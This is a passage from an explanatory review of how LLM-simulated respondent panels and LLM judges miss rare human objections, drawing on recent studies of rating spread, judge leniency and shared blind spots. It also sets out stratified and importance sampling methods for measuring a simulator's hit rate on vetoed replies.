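On a rating scale, the same tendency makes the simulated ratings bunch around the middle, so an extreme rating may disappear even though the average is right. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared the standard deviations of simulated and human answers to each item in four public datasets, using a ratio in which 1 would mean equal spread. It used the original researchers' simulators, most of which predicted the answers of specific people.

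| Dataset | Simulator | Median ratio, simulated to human |
|---|---|---|
| Megastudy (18 studies of one participant pool) | GPT-4.1 | 0.63 |
| Twin-2K-500 (a large personal survey) | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.58 |
| SocSci210 (social science experiments) | fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B | 0.49 |
| American National Election Studies, 2016 | GPT-3 | 0.99 |

If ratings follow a bell curve, about 2.3 percent of people give a rating more than two standard deviations above the mean. With the same mean and half the spread, as in SocSci210, the share above that same rating falls to about 3 in 100,000. Real ratings rarely follow a bell curve, but the tail will usually shrink much more than the spread.

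Some narrowing is legitimate because people answer the same question a little differently from one month to the next, and a good prediction of a person's usual answer leaves out that variation. In Twin-2K-500, where people answered some questions twice, Ahn and colleagues estimate that 61 percent of the variance around each item's average was stable. A perfect prediction of the stable part would have about 0.78 times the human spread, so 0.58 is still too narrow.

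Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, found a direct case of refusals missing from simulated answers. Their human data come from an unpublished 2010 experiment, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. For each of 12 instant noodle promotions, 52 Koreans in their twenties decided whether to buy, which brand to choose and how many packs to take. Ten models then answered as the same people.

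Four of the ten models chose to buy noodles under every promotion. Their mean error in the purchase rate was 0.048, which means that real people declined to buy in about 5 percent of decisions, or roughly 30 of 624. The error was this small even though the models reproduced none of those refusals.

For the number of packs, Moon and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which here is the average number of packs by which the simulated answers would have to shift to match the human distribution. As a baseline, they pooled all the human answers and used that one distribution for every promotion. This baseline was 0.64 packs away from the human answers on average, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 1.47 away. Qwen3-VL 8B came closest to the human averages, with an error of 0.73 packs, but its Wasserstein distance was 1.81.

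The yardstick uses human answers that the models didn't have, and it is hard to beat here because the promotions changed people's behaviour only modestly. The models did much better on the choice of brand, where several beat every yardstick. So the loss of variety seems to be less severe for a choice between three brands that all have a following than for a question to which people rarely answer "no".

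### Measuring distance to the nearest simulated person

A panel can also give every answer in the right proportion and still contain the wrong people, because it combines the answers in ways that real people don't. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, propose a measure of this, the respondent coverage gap (RCG). It compares complete sets of answers:

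RCG = D(human to simulated) / D(human to human)

To compute the numerator, the researcher finds each real respondent's most similar simulated respondent and measures the distance between them. This distance is the average difference across all questions, with each difference ranging from 0 to 1. D is the 95th percentile of these distances, so 95 percent of real respondents have a simulated counterpart at least that close. The denominator is calculated the same way, using each person's most similar other human. An RCG of 1 means the panel covers people as well as a fresh human sample would, and a higher value means it leaves some of them further from any counterpart.

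Kumagae and Kaneko took 100 questions from the US part of the World Values Survey and 100 from the 2024 American National Election Studies (ANES). They formed several hundred demographic groups per survey, had six models simulate 100 people in each group, and compared the simulated people with random draws of 100 real members. The prompt for each question included up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers, so that the person's answers could be consistent with each other.

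They also built panels without a language model. One draws each answer independently from the group's real percentages, so a simulated person's answers are unrelated. Another uses a Gaussian copula, which also reproduces the correlations between pairs of answers.

| Panel | RCG, World Values Survey | RCG, ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Separate human sample | 1.001 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.041 | 1.091 |
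| Independent answers | 1.158 | 1.250 |
| Six language models | 1.199 to 1.275 | 1.277 to 1.370 |

All six models did worse than drawing answers independently. The comparison favours the statistical panels, which Kumagae and Kaneko fitted to real members of each group. When they fitted the panels to different people from those used for scoring, the models still did worse, except that Llama 3.3 70B nearly tied with independent answers on ANES.

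Part of the gap comes from wrong percentages on individual questions. After Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the models' answers to match the human percentages on each question, all six models beat the independent panel, with values from 1.126 to 1.232 over the two surveys. They still did worse than the copula, so they were also combining answers incorrectly.

Measuring the distance from each simulated person to the nearest human, instead of the reverse, separates two kinds of failure. In the World Values Survey, Llama 3.3 70B's simulated people clustered around typical respondents. They were unusually close to real people, with a ratio of 0.72, but left many real people without a near match. On ANES, Qwen3.5 9B had a ratio of 1.21, so some of its simulated people resembled nobody in the human sample. A panel with the first problem would tend to miss objections, while a panel with the second might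 raise objections that no real person holds.

Increasing the panel size helps, but slowly. With 10,000 simulated people per group, a hundred times the number of humans, three open-weight models had an RCG between 1.09 and 1.13 on the World Values Survey. The independent panel had reached 1.003 by that size. Kumagae and Kaneko estimate that the models would need at least half a million simulated people per group to reach 1 on that survey.

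Kumagae and Kaneko chose the 95th percentile so that a few outliers would not determine the result. This is a drawback for rare objections, because the outliers may be the objectors. In a sample of 100, a panel could match 98 people well, have no counterpart for two bereaved readers, and still score about 1. When they repeated the calculation with the largest distance instead, every model still scored above 1 and above the independent panel.

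The largest distance doesn't fully solve the problem, because each distance is an average over 100 questions. If a simulated person agrees with a real one on 99 questions but accepts something the real person would veto, the distance between them is at most 0.01, which counts as an excellent match. So although RCG can detect when a kind of person is missing, it can easily fail to detect a missing objection to a single item.

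### Richer personas and fine-tuning

If thin descriptions cause the problem, longer ones should help. Doudkin had Claude Haiku 4.5 turn the four attributes into a short first-person profile covering work, household and daily life, then answer the life-events question from that profile. Across 30 demographic groups, the number of options whose share differed at all between groups rose from 4 to 9 of 13. Error fell from 11.4 to 9.6 points for single answers and from 6.1 to 4.5 for probabilities. The profiles contain no new facts about anybody, so the added variety comes from details the model made up.

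Ahn and colleagues tested personas built from real information about participants. They measured how much of the variation around each item's average the predictions explained. A simulator that gives everyone the average answer explains none of it. In the Megastudy, GPT-4.1 explained 0.1 percent with an empty persona, 2.2 percent with demographics, and 4.4 percent with each participant's full record from earlier surveys. A simple regression on the same records explained 9.0 percent, so the records held information that the model didn't use, though the regression had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the same items.

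Most stable differences between people are in how they react to particular questions. In Twin-2K-500, lasting reactions to particular items accounted for 54.8 percent of the variance around the item averages, and a general tendency to answer high or low accounted for 6.4 percent. GPT-4.1 mini recovered only about a tenth of the item-specific part. One person's objection to one reply is an item-specific reaction. A long biography helps only if it includes something relevant to the reply, as phenylketonuria is to the diet drink.

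Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on human answers, can bring the spread of its predictions closer to the human spread while making the predictions less accurate. When the Megastudy fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, the spread rose from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread. But the item-specific variance the model recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points, and the gap between its average rating of an item and the human average grew from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale. A developer who checked only the spread would have judged the fine-tuning a success. A panel like this might produce about as many severe ratings as real people do, but give many of them to the wrong items.

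Gains from fine-tuning can also fail to carry over to new studies. In SocSci210, one fine-tuned model explained 7.6 percent of the variation in studies it had trained on and 0.7 percent in studies it hadn't. GPT-4o mini, a different model not fine-tuned on any of these studies, explained 1.5 percent in the first set and 1.8 percent in the second.

When Kumagae and Kaneko included all of a simulated person's earlier answers in the prompt, instead of up to three, RCG fell for every model on both surveys, but never to the copula's level. Changing the temperature moved RCG by no more than 0.033 for any model.

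Stronger models and more reasoning gave mixed results. GPT-5.4 had a lower RCG than GPT-5.4 nano on both surveys, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a lower RCG than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on ANES but not on the World Values Survey. But in every case, the stronger model's simulated people clustered more tightly around typical respondents. More reasoning also increased clustering in both models that Kumagae and Kaneko tested, even where it lowered RCG. In the noodle experiment, asking for written reasoning before the answer moved the simulated distributions further from the human ones. Moon and colleagues suggest that writing a justification first leaves the model with fewer plausible answers.

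## How LLM judges treat severe ratings and rejections

An LLM judge gives a single verdict on each item, so it can't miss an objection by leaving the objector off a panel, but it can still miss one in other ways. Suppose a team blocks any reply rated 5 (unacceptable) on a five-point scale, and people would give a 5 to a reply that recommends a dangerous dose. If the judge gives that reply a lower rating, the team won't block it.

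A judge that avoids the end of the scale might give this reply a 4. The team would release it, but the rating would still stand out, and the team could catch such replies by also blocking 4s. A judge that accepts what people reject might give it a 2, the same rating as hundreds of harmless replies, so no cut-off could separate it from them. The team could ask more judges, and if each of 14 judges catches 20 percent of the vetoes and their mistakes are independent, 96 percent of the vetoes will be caught by at least one judge. If the judges all miss the same replies, 14 judges will catch no more than one does.

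### Avoiding the ends of the scale

Central-tendency bias is the habit of avoiding extreme ratings. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) found this bias in models that scored the Clock Drawing Test, a screening test for cognitive impairment in which the patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven. Scores run from 0, for a drawing not recognisable as a clock, to 5, for an accurate one. The test set had 597 drawings, about 100 for each score.

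GPT-5 came within one point of the human score on 92 percent of the drawings. But it matched the human score on only 35 percent of the drawings that people scored 0 and 22 percent of those they scored 5. It scored most of the others one point closer to the middle, giving a 1 to 57 of the 97 zeros and a 4 to 60 of the 100 fives. Some of this shift is unavoidable, because an error at the end of a scale can only go inward. An image model that the researchers trained on human scores also erred towards the middle on 25.6 percent of all drawings, compared with 34.0 percent for GPT-5.

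GPT-5 rarely gave the lowest score, 0, but used it accurately, giving it to only 2 of the drawings that people scored 1. At the top of the scale, it gave a 5 to 26 drawings that people scored 4 and to fewer drawings that people scored 5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model can give the top score but tends not to. These figures also mean that a 5 from GPT-5 did not distinguish drawings that people scored 5 from those they scored 4, and adjusting the scale could not fix this.

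Changing the prompt helped only partly. When the researchers added 30 scored example drawings, GPT-5 correctly identified 52 percent of the fives but still only 41 percent of the zeros. They also tried removing the medical vocabulary in case it was making the model's scores cautious, but the share of fives correctly identified fell to 5 percent.

Whether this bias causes misses depends on where the cut-off is. The study's screening rule counts a score of 3 or lower as impaired, so a drawing that an LLM scores 1 instead of 0 is still flagged. With this rule, the four LLMs caught between 88 and 99 percent of the impaired drawings, and their main weakness was false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which caught the most, also flagged 72 percent of the unimpaired drawings. If a clinic instead reserved urgent referral for drawings that scored 0, GPT-5 would miss nearly two-thirds of the cases.

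### Fewer top ratings but wider averages

In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) studied ratings of social harm. They had 23 models write roughly 650,000 short stories in ten languages and looked for traits that occurred together unusually often, such as Jewish characters working in finance. They then asked 247 people in the UK whether each of 1,580 such associations reinforced a harmful stereotype, on a scale from 1 to 5. About eight people rated each association, and the 23 models answered the same question.

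The average model rating and the average human rating had a rank correlation of 0.62. The models' averages were only about 0.11 points lower, but the models gave the top rating of 5 about a third as often as people did. If a single 5 counted as a veto, a panel of these models would cast about a third as many vetoes as a human panel of the same size.

Yet the models' average ratings varied more across the associations than the human averages did. This is possible because the models agreed with one another more than people did. Suppose two of eight people rate an association 5 and the other six rate it 2, for an average of 2.75. If every model rates it 4, the models' average is further from the middle of the scale, even though none of them used the top rating. A developer who checked for central-tendency bias by comparing the spread of item averages would miss it, because the lack of extreme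 ratings shows only in the individual ratings.

Whether the models under-rated or over-rated harm also depended on the subject of the stereotype. They under-rated the harm of stereotypes about age, marital status, political orientation, education, urban or rural residence, employment, income, religion and immigration status by 0.13 to 0.31 points on average. They over-rated the harm of stereotypes about gender (by 0.12 points) and gender alignment (by 0.15). Le Jeune and colleagues point out that gender has long been a focus of fairness research and safety training.

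Some providers' models gave harsher ratings overall, but once the researchers removed that difference, models from American, European and Chinese providers showed much the same pattern. A team worried about missing an objection to a stereotype about poor people would therefore gain little by adding a judge from another company.

These average gaps are small, and they don't measure the hit rate for severe objections. The human panel was also about 90 percent White and entirely British, and Le Jeune and colleagues expect that another panel would produce a different list of attributes. Six of the seven authors work for Giskard AI, which sells testing for AI systems and benefits when tests find faults. The team has released the ratings and code, so others can check the result.

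### Accepting what people reject

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured how often judges catch errors. They had models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Human experts labelled nearly 6,000 pieces of feedback from six of the models as valid or invalid, and 14 models then judged the same feedback. About 7.5 percent of the feedback was invalid, because it gave incorrect advice or referred to code that the student hadn't written.

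Most of the judges rejected less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback and less than 4 percent of the valid feedback. If a rejection counts as an objection, these are the hit rate and the false alarm rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest hit rate, 53.5 percent, but it also rejected 16.2 percent of the valid feedback. Since valid feedback was about twelve times as common, only about one in five of its rejections would be correct.

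The judges also tended to miss the same errors. Either 26 or 29 percent of the invalid feedback got past all 14 judges (the paper gives both figures). If each judge had missed 75 percent independently, less than 2 percent would have got past all of them.

A majority vote of the 14 judges rejected 19.2 percent of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues also tried a minority veto, which rejects a piece of feedback if at least 4 of the 14 judges do. This rejected 30.9 percent of the invalid feedback while still accepting 95.5 percent of the valid feedback. They chose four by testing thresholds against the human labels, so another task may need a different one. Letting a single judge veto feedback would catch at most 74 percent of the invalid feedback, and it could reject up to 42 percent of the valid feedback, because the judges unanimously accepted only about 58 percent of it.

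Jain and colleagues mainly wanted to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid, and the minority veto estimated this to within 2.8 percentage points, even though it missed seven in ten invalid pieces of feedback. Over all the labelled feedback, the rates above imply that the veto accepted about 310 invalid pieces and rejected about 250 valid ones. These errors nearly cancel, so the estimated valid share is about 93.5 percent, close to the true share of 92.4 percent.

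Their other method is a regression that estimates how lenient each judge is. For every pair of a judge and a feedback-writing model, it assumes that

share accepted = g × a + (1 − g) × (1 − r)

where g is the share of the model's feedback that is valid, a is the share of valid feedback that the judge accepts, and r is the share of invalid feedback that it rejects. With 14 judges and 14 writers there are 196 observed acceptance shares, from which the regression estimates 42 unknowns. Without human labels, it was off by up to 15.8 points, since a high acceptance share can mean either good feedback or a lenient judge. With human labels for five writers, the largest error on the sixth fell to 1.2 points. The regression corrects only the totals, so it can't tell a team which pieces of feedback to block.

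### From wrong code to contested harm

Several lessons from programming feedback also apply to judgments that vary by reader. Only some readers find a joke about illness intolerable, whereas a hint that refers to code the student never wrote is wrong no matter who reads it. In any field, if objections are rare, a lenient judge will look accurate, and adding judges won't help with problems they all miss.

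The rates may not apply to contested harms. The regression assumes that a judge rejects the same share of invalid outputs from every writer. For a contested harm, that share depends on whose objections count, so there is no single share to estimate. A judge might reproduce most of young readers' objections but few of religious readers' objections. Jain and colleagues leave subjective tasks to future work.

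Some medical judgments fall between these cases, since doctors share medical knowledge but differ in caution. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, cut off the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and had four models reply. A good reply would acknowledge the missing information or ask for it instead of giving a confident answer. The same four models then judged the replies, and two independent clinicians labelled a sample of 50 without seeing the models' verdicts.

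The judges approved between 66 and 84 percent of the sample. The stricter clinician approved 26 replies (52 percent) and rejected 24. Afrasyab's error counts give each judge's hits and false alarms against this clinician's decisions.

| Judge | Rejections caught, out of 24 | Acceptable replies rejected, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12 | 2 |
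| Grok 4.3 | 15 | 2 |
| Veto by any of the four | 16 | 3 |

Rejecting a reply if any judge disliked it caught twice as many human rejections as rejecting it only if fewer than two judges liked it. However, this veto rule caught only one more than Grok 4.3 did alone. It missed the other eight rejections, which were among the 31 replies that all four judges approved.

The more lenient clinician approved 70 percent of the replies. Grok 4.3 was slightly stricter, but the difference could be due to chance. Only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than this clinician. The two clinicians disagreed on 13 of the 50 replies, so whether a team considers a judge lenient could depend on which clinician it chooses. Under a veto rule, the stricter clinician's view would prevail, and every judge was too lenient by that standard.

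The sample is small, and a behaviour that a clinician rejects half the time is not rare. According to Afrasyab's own audit, some of the shortened messages could still be answered safely. Afrasyab, a physician at the company Kinvectum AB, also labelled the replies and discloses this as a conflict of interest, but the comparisons above use only the two outside clinicians' labels.

### When judges agree with one another

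In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2026) tested whether agreement between judges is a sign that their ratings are right, as developers often assume. Three people and five models rated 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Task quality, meaning whether an answer met verifiable requirements, was the only criterion on which ratings could be checked. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of raters.

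| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |

On linguistic acceptability, the judges agreed with one another as much as people agreed with one another, but they agreed with people only 58 percent as much. A developer who saw only the agreement among judges might conclude that they were as reliable as people. The gap was much smaller for task quality.

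Averaging several judges helps up to a point. Mukherjee and colleagues measured how closely LLM judges correlated with the average of two people's ratings, and compared this with a third person's correlation. On linguistic acceptability, one judge's correlation was about 0.25, five judges together reached about 0.38, and the third person reached 0.43. (The paper reports angles, which convert to these correlations.) By extrapolation, the correlation would level off near 0.40 however many similar judges were added. On hallucinations, it would level off at 0.43, compared with the third person's 0.44.

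Mukherjee and colleagues emphasise that the judges never catch up, but the gaps are narrow and extrapolated from five judges. However, the comparison favours the judges because it compares an average of many judges with a single person, and averaging more people would also improve the human result.

Fine-tuning didn't remove the shared error either. On a separate set of health answers, it widened the spread of three models' ratings from about a third of the human spread to slightly more than the full spread, but the correlation between the models' ratings and human ratings rose only from 0.08 to 0.13.

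Correlations are only indirect evidence about rare objections. The invalid feedback that all 14 judges missed is more direct evidence of a shared blind spot, though it comes from a task with checkable answers.

### Judges that object more readily than people

In some tasks, LLM judges object too much. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) compared nine models with human raters of hate speech, using a corpus of 50,070 social media comments rated by 11,143 people. The raters answered ten questions about each comment, ranging from its sentiment and respectfulness to whether it dehumanised a group or called for violence or genocide.

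To separate a strict rater from a hateful comment, Sachdeva and Boudol used a Rasch model, a statistical method from educational testing. It predicts the odds that a rater will choose one answer over the next milder one:

log odds = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − threshold of the rater − height of the step between the two answers

A rater with a high threshold flags fewer comments. Sachdeva and Boudol call this threshold "severity", even though a more severe rater in this sense objects less. They kept the human estimates for comments and questions, then estimated the models' thresholds from 70 comments, each rated by more than 200 people.

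All nine models had lower thresholds than the median person, so they flagged hateful features more readily. They labelled comments as hate speech even more readily than their overall thresholds predicted, but they were generally less ready than predicted to label comments as dehumanising people or calling for violence or genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol looked at the largest disagreements and suggest that models interpret the gravest questions more literally than people do. A judge like this could produce false alarms under a rule that blocks hate speech and miss calls for violence under a rule that blocks only those.

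All nine models also flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general thresholds predicted, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. Reversing the order of the questions nearly halved the odds that GPT-OSS 120B would choose a more hateful answer over the next milder one, although the change was statistically significant only for the four least capable models.

Across a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less (the correlation between threshold and a general capability index was 0.52). A team that replaces its judge with a newer model may therefore get fewer objections from the same prompt.

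An LLM judge that is more sensitive than the median person can still miss a rare objection. If 2 readers in 100 object to a comment, the median reader doesn't, and a judge stricter than that reader can still accept it. The judge might also object to many comments that nobody else minds while missing the one that a particular group finds threatening.

### Errors on texts that divide people

An LLM judge that disagrees with a person is not always wrong. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts per study. Thirteen models and the three authors, all PhD students, independently classified the texts using the same instructions.

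Recent models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another, and better than crowd workers did. Models disagreed with one another and with the students mainly on texts that also divided the students. Clearer instructions increased agreement among the students and between them and the models. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that ambiguous texts and rules cause much of the disagreement, and propose having humans review the texts on which models disagree.

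Afrasyab's medical replies give some support to this proposal. The four judges were split on 13 replies, and the stricter clinician rejected 10 of them. But reviewing only the split cases would leave out the eight rejected replies that all four judges had approved, because disagreement between judges can't reveal an objection they all miss.

A group of three students with similar training is unlikely to include anyone who would raise a rare objection. The study is good evidence that models can replace careful coders on ordinary classifications, but it hardly tests whether they can reproduce objections that depend on unusual knowledge or experience.

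Judges can also do well on a moral question when a written standard defines the violation. In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) had experts label 4,496 chatbot responses by whether they respected the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. LLM judges detected violations with a weighted F1 score of 89.8 percent. (F1 combines precision and hit rate, and the weighted version averages the labels' F1 scores, counting common labels more.) However, about a quarter of the responses violated the declaration, so violations were not rare in this test.

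### Whether the direction of error can be assumed

Whether an LLM judge is too lenient or too strict depends on the question, the cut-off and the people whose judgments serve as the reference, and one judge can err in both directions on the same task. A correction that helps on one task can therefore do harm on another. For example, a minority veto helps when judges accept too much, but it would add false alarms to a hate speech filter whose judges already flag more than people do.

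Misses seem most likely when the judge has to find a factual error, use the last point on a scale or confirm the most serious form of a harm, while a broad label such as "hate speech" is more likely to produce false alarms. These are guesses from a handful of tasks, and most of the objections in those tasks were far more common than 1 in 100. To learn which way a judge errs on rare objections, a developer has to count its misses on items that real people rejected and its false alarms on items that they accepted.

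## Choosing items so that rare objections appear in the test

To count a simulator's misses, a researcher needs replies that people veto, and a random sample contains very few of them. In the running example, people veto 100 of 10,000 replies, so 500 randomly chosen replies will include about 5 vetoes. The simulator's true hit rate is 20 percent, so on average it catches one of the five. About a third of the time it catches none, which gives a measured hit rate of 0, and about a quarter of the time it catches two or more, which gives a measured rate of at least 40 percent. Even if it catches exactly one, the 95 percent confidence interval for the hit rate runs from 0.5 to 72 percent. These figures assume that one human verdict is enough to establish whether people would veto a reply.

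Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show how the error depends on the base rate. For N randomly chosen replies, accuracy a, hit rate h and base rate b,

variance of measured accuracy = a × (1 − a) / N

variance of measured hit rate = h × (1 − h) / (N × b)

With 500 replies, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is about 0.5 percentage points for accuracy and 18 points for the hit rate. Reducing the hit rate's standard error to 5 points would require 6,400 ratings at a base rate of 1 percent, and 64,000 at a base rate of 0.1 percent.

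### What a sample without vetoes can show

If people veto 1 in 1,000 replies, a random sample of 500 replies will contain no vetoes about 61 percent of the time. From such a sample, the researcher can't conclude that people would veto nothing, but can set an upper limit on the veto rate. If the veto rate is p, the chance that n randomly drawn replies include no vetoes is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, which is therefore the upper 95 percent confidence limit.

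If none of n replies contains a veto, the rule of three puts the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the veto rate at about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. For 500 replies without a veto, the limit is 0.6 percent, so a pool of 10,000 could still contain up to about 60 vetoes.

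### Drawing likely objections more often

An enriched sample is a test set in which the researcher deliberately over-represents items likely to draw objections. The procedure has four steps.

1. Score the pool. Every reply gets a score for how likely people are to object to it, for example from a list of sensitive words or from another model.
2. Choose the selection chances. In stratified sampling, the researcher sorts the replies into groups, called strata, and draws a set number at random from each. In importance sampling, each reply has its own chance of selection, which rises with its score.
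3. Collect human ratings of the selected replies. The researcher should keep the scores from the raters and bear in mind that a run of bad replies may change how they judge.
4. Apply sampling weights. A reply's weight is the inverse of its chance of selection, so a reply with a 1 in 2 chance counts as two replies.

Every reply needs a chance above zero, and the researcher has to record the chances when drawing the sample. The hit rate is then

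estimated hit rate = total weight of sampled replies that both people and the simulator veto / total weight of sampled replies that people veto

Suppose an independent signal, such as user complaints, flags 1,000 of the 9,930 replies the simulator passed, including 60 of the 80 misses. The researcher can then rate 870 replies as follows.

| Group | Replies | Human vetoes in the group | Replies rated | Weight | Vetoes expected in the sample |
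|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetoed by the simulator | 70 | 20 | 70 | 1 | 20 |
| Passed, but flagged by the signal | 1,000 | 60 | 500 | 2 | 30 |
| Passed and not flagged | 8,930 | 20 | 300 | 29.8 | 0.7 |

Without weights, the estimated hit rate would be about 20 in 50, or 40 percent, twice the true figure, because the enriched sample contains every veto the simulator caught but only a fraction of those it missed.

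The researcher has to add up the weighted counts before dividing. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (Gray, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that instead computes a score within each stratum and then averages the scores, weighted by stratum size. Because the simulator's own verdicts define the groups in the table, the hit rate is 100 percent in the first group and 0 in the other two. Averaging these rates, weighted by group size, gives 0.7 percent.

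The sampling variance of the weighted estimate is approximately

variance = (1 / V²) × sum of (1/s − 1) × (c − h)²

The sum covers the V replies in the pool that people would veto. For each reply, s is its chance of selection, and c is 1 if the simulator also vetoes it and 0 otherwise. A veto with a small chance of selection adds a lot to the variance. At a hit rate of 20 percent, a veto that the simulator caught adds 16 times as much as a missed one with the same chance of selection. It is therefore worth rating every reply the simulator vetoed, and there are only 70 of them here.

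With the design in the table, the standard error of the hit rate is about 5 points, compared with 13 for a random sample of 870. Most of this gain comes from rating all 70 of the simulator's vetoes. Rating those 70 and a random 800 of the replies that passed would already reduce the standard error to 6 points. The signal increases the number of misses in the sample from about 6 to about 31, which is very useful for learning what the simulator overlooks but makes the hit rate only slightly more precise.

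About nine-tenths of the remaining variance comes from the 20 vetoes that nothing flagged. Moving 200 ratings from the flagged to the unflagged replies would reduce the standard error to about 4.3 points. The best split depends on how many vetoes each group contains. The researcher doesn't know this at the start but can make a first guess from a small pilot.

### How many ratings the methods save

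Gray and colleagues at the Reserve Bank of Australia simulated a classifier that looks for paragraphs about wages in notes of interviews with firms. They compared sampling 600 paragraphs at random with sampling 60 from each of ten score bands, repeating each design 1,000 times. Sampling by score band reduced the spread of the estimated hit rate from 0.034 to 0.014. The paper calls these figures variances, but the formula for random samples gives 0.034 as the standard deviation, so the variance probably fell almost sixfold. The setting favoured sampling by score band because paragraphs with low scores were very rarely about wages.

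Marchant and Rubinstein tested an adaptive version of importance sampling, which updates each item's chance of being selected after every batch of labels. In one task, a classifier looked for pairs of records that described the same thing, and only about 1 pair in 1,000 did. Random and stratified sampling estimated the classifier's F1, which combines precision and hit rate, with at least ten times the mean squared error of importance sampling. On a set of tweets split evenly between two labels, random sampling was competitive. The method therefore helps most when the judgment is rare.

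In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) combined the two approaches. They divided the items into strata, allocated labels to each stratum in proportion to its size, and drew items within each stratum according to their scores. The table shows the mean squared error of a random sample divided by that of their method with the same number of labels. A value of 9 means that 100 labels chosen by their method gave about the same error as 900 chosen at random.

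| Data | Error rate | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Proprietary data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Proprietary data | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Digits (a smaller digit set) | 3.78% | 80 | not shown | 3.44 | 2.20 |

On the breast cancer data, the scores predicted the classifier's errors poorly, and importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling. Adding stratification made up for this. But the combined method can do worse than importance sampling alone, because fixing the number of labels in each stratum prevents it from putting more labels where the errors are. In the running example, a proportional split would put only 81 of the 800 ratings on the flagged replies and lose nearly all of the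 signal's benefit. An adaptive method did better still on MNIST, with a value of 10.31 for 100 labels.

These results are for the overall error rate, not the hit rate. Estimating the two is closely related, because every error among the replies a simulator has passed is a miss. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro also picked the settings they show from a larger set, so a team that must choose its settings before seeing any labels may gain less.

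### Why the simulator's own score is not enough

In all of these experiments, the scores came from the classifier under test. A researcher could do the same with a simulator that outputs a rating or a probability, by sampling the replies it almost vetoed at a higher rate. This finds misses near the cut-off, but not a reply recommending a dangerous dose that an LLM judge rates the same as hundreds of harmless replies.

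*Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues, 2021) shows both the appeal and the danger of this approach. Its algorithm estimates F1 for image classifiers that look for rare categories, each making up at most 0.1 percent of the images. The algorithm uses the labels collected so far to correct the classifier's scores, uses the corrected scores to choose more images to label, and repeats. It matched competing methods with up to ten times fewer labels.

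To achieve this with fewer than 300 labels, the algorithm at first draws only from the highest-scoring images, then gradually widens the range. Poms and colleagues acknowledge that this may undersample the classifier's misses, but they found that the reduction in variance far outweighed the bias. With the running example's 70 simulator vetoes, the algorithm would have collected about 310 labels after five rounds, all from the 1,260 highest-scoring replies, so it could not by then have selected any miss among the other 8,740. A simpler method in the same study, which labels only the top-scoring images, consistently overestimated F1 with few labels. Poms and colleagues attribute its poor performance on a set of over a million images to its failure to sample the classifier's misses.

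The shortcut works for images because most real examples of a category score fairly high, even when the classifier rejects them. But if a simulator doesn't detect a reason for objecting, it has no basis for giving the reply a high score. Even when Doudkin asked personas for probabilities, some options got exactly zero.

Very small selection chances also make the estimated number of misses unreliable. In a pool with 80 missed vetoes, one with a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection counts as 1,000 misses if it is sampled and as none if it isn't. Marchant and Rubinstein suggest mixing some random sampling into the selection chances for teams that want to reuse the labels for other measures. This also limits the weights. If a fifth of 500 ratings go to random draws from all 10,000 replies, every reply has at least about a 1 percent chance of selection, so no weight is much above 100.

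Random draws also help when a team compares several simulators on one set of ratings. Poms and colleagues found that using a test set chosen for one image model on another at most doubled the mean squared error, possibly because the models were similar. The error could increase more for a simulator with quite different misses.

### Signals from outside the simulator

User complaints and harm reports come from people, such as the recently bereaved, whose experience a panel may lack. However, a user given a dangerous dose may not realise that anything is wrong, and most people who mind a joke won't report it.

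A list of sensitive subjects can flag a reply even if nobody has noticed a fault in it. A list that includes diets and sweeteners, for example, would flag a reply about the diet drink that people with phenylketonuria have to avoid. Most flagged replies will be harmless, but that doesn't matter much. In the running example, people accept 94 percent of flagged replies, yet vetoes are about 27 times as common among them as among unflagged replies. The main weakness is that the list contains only subjects that somebody thought of.

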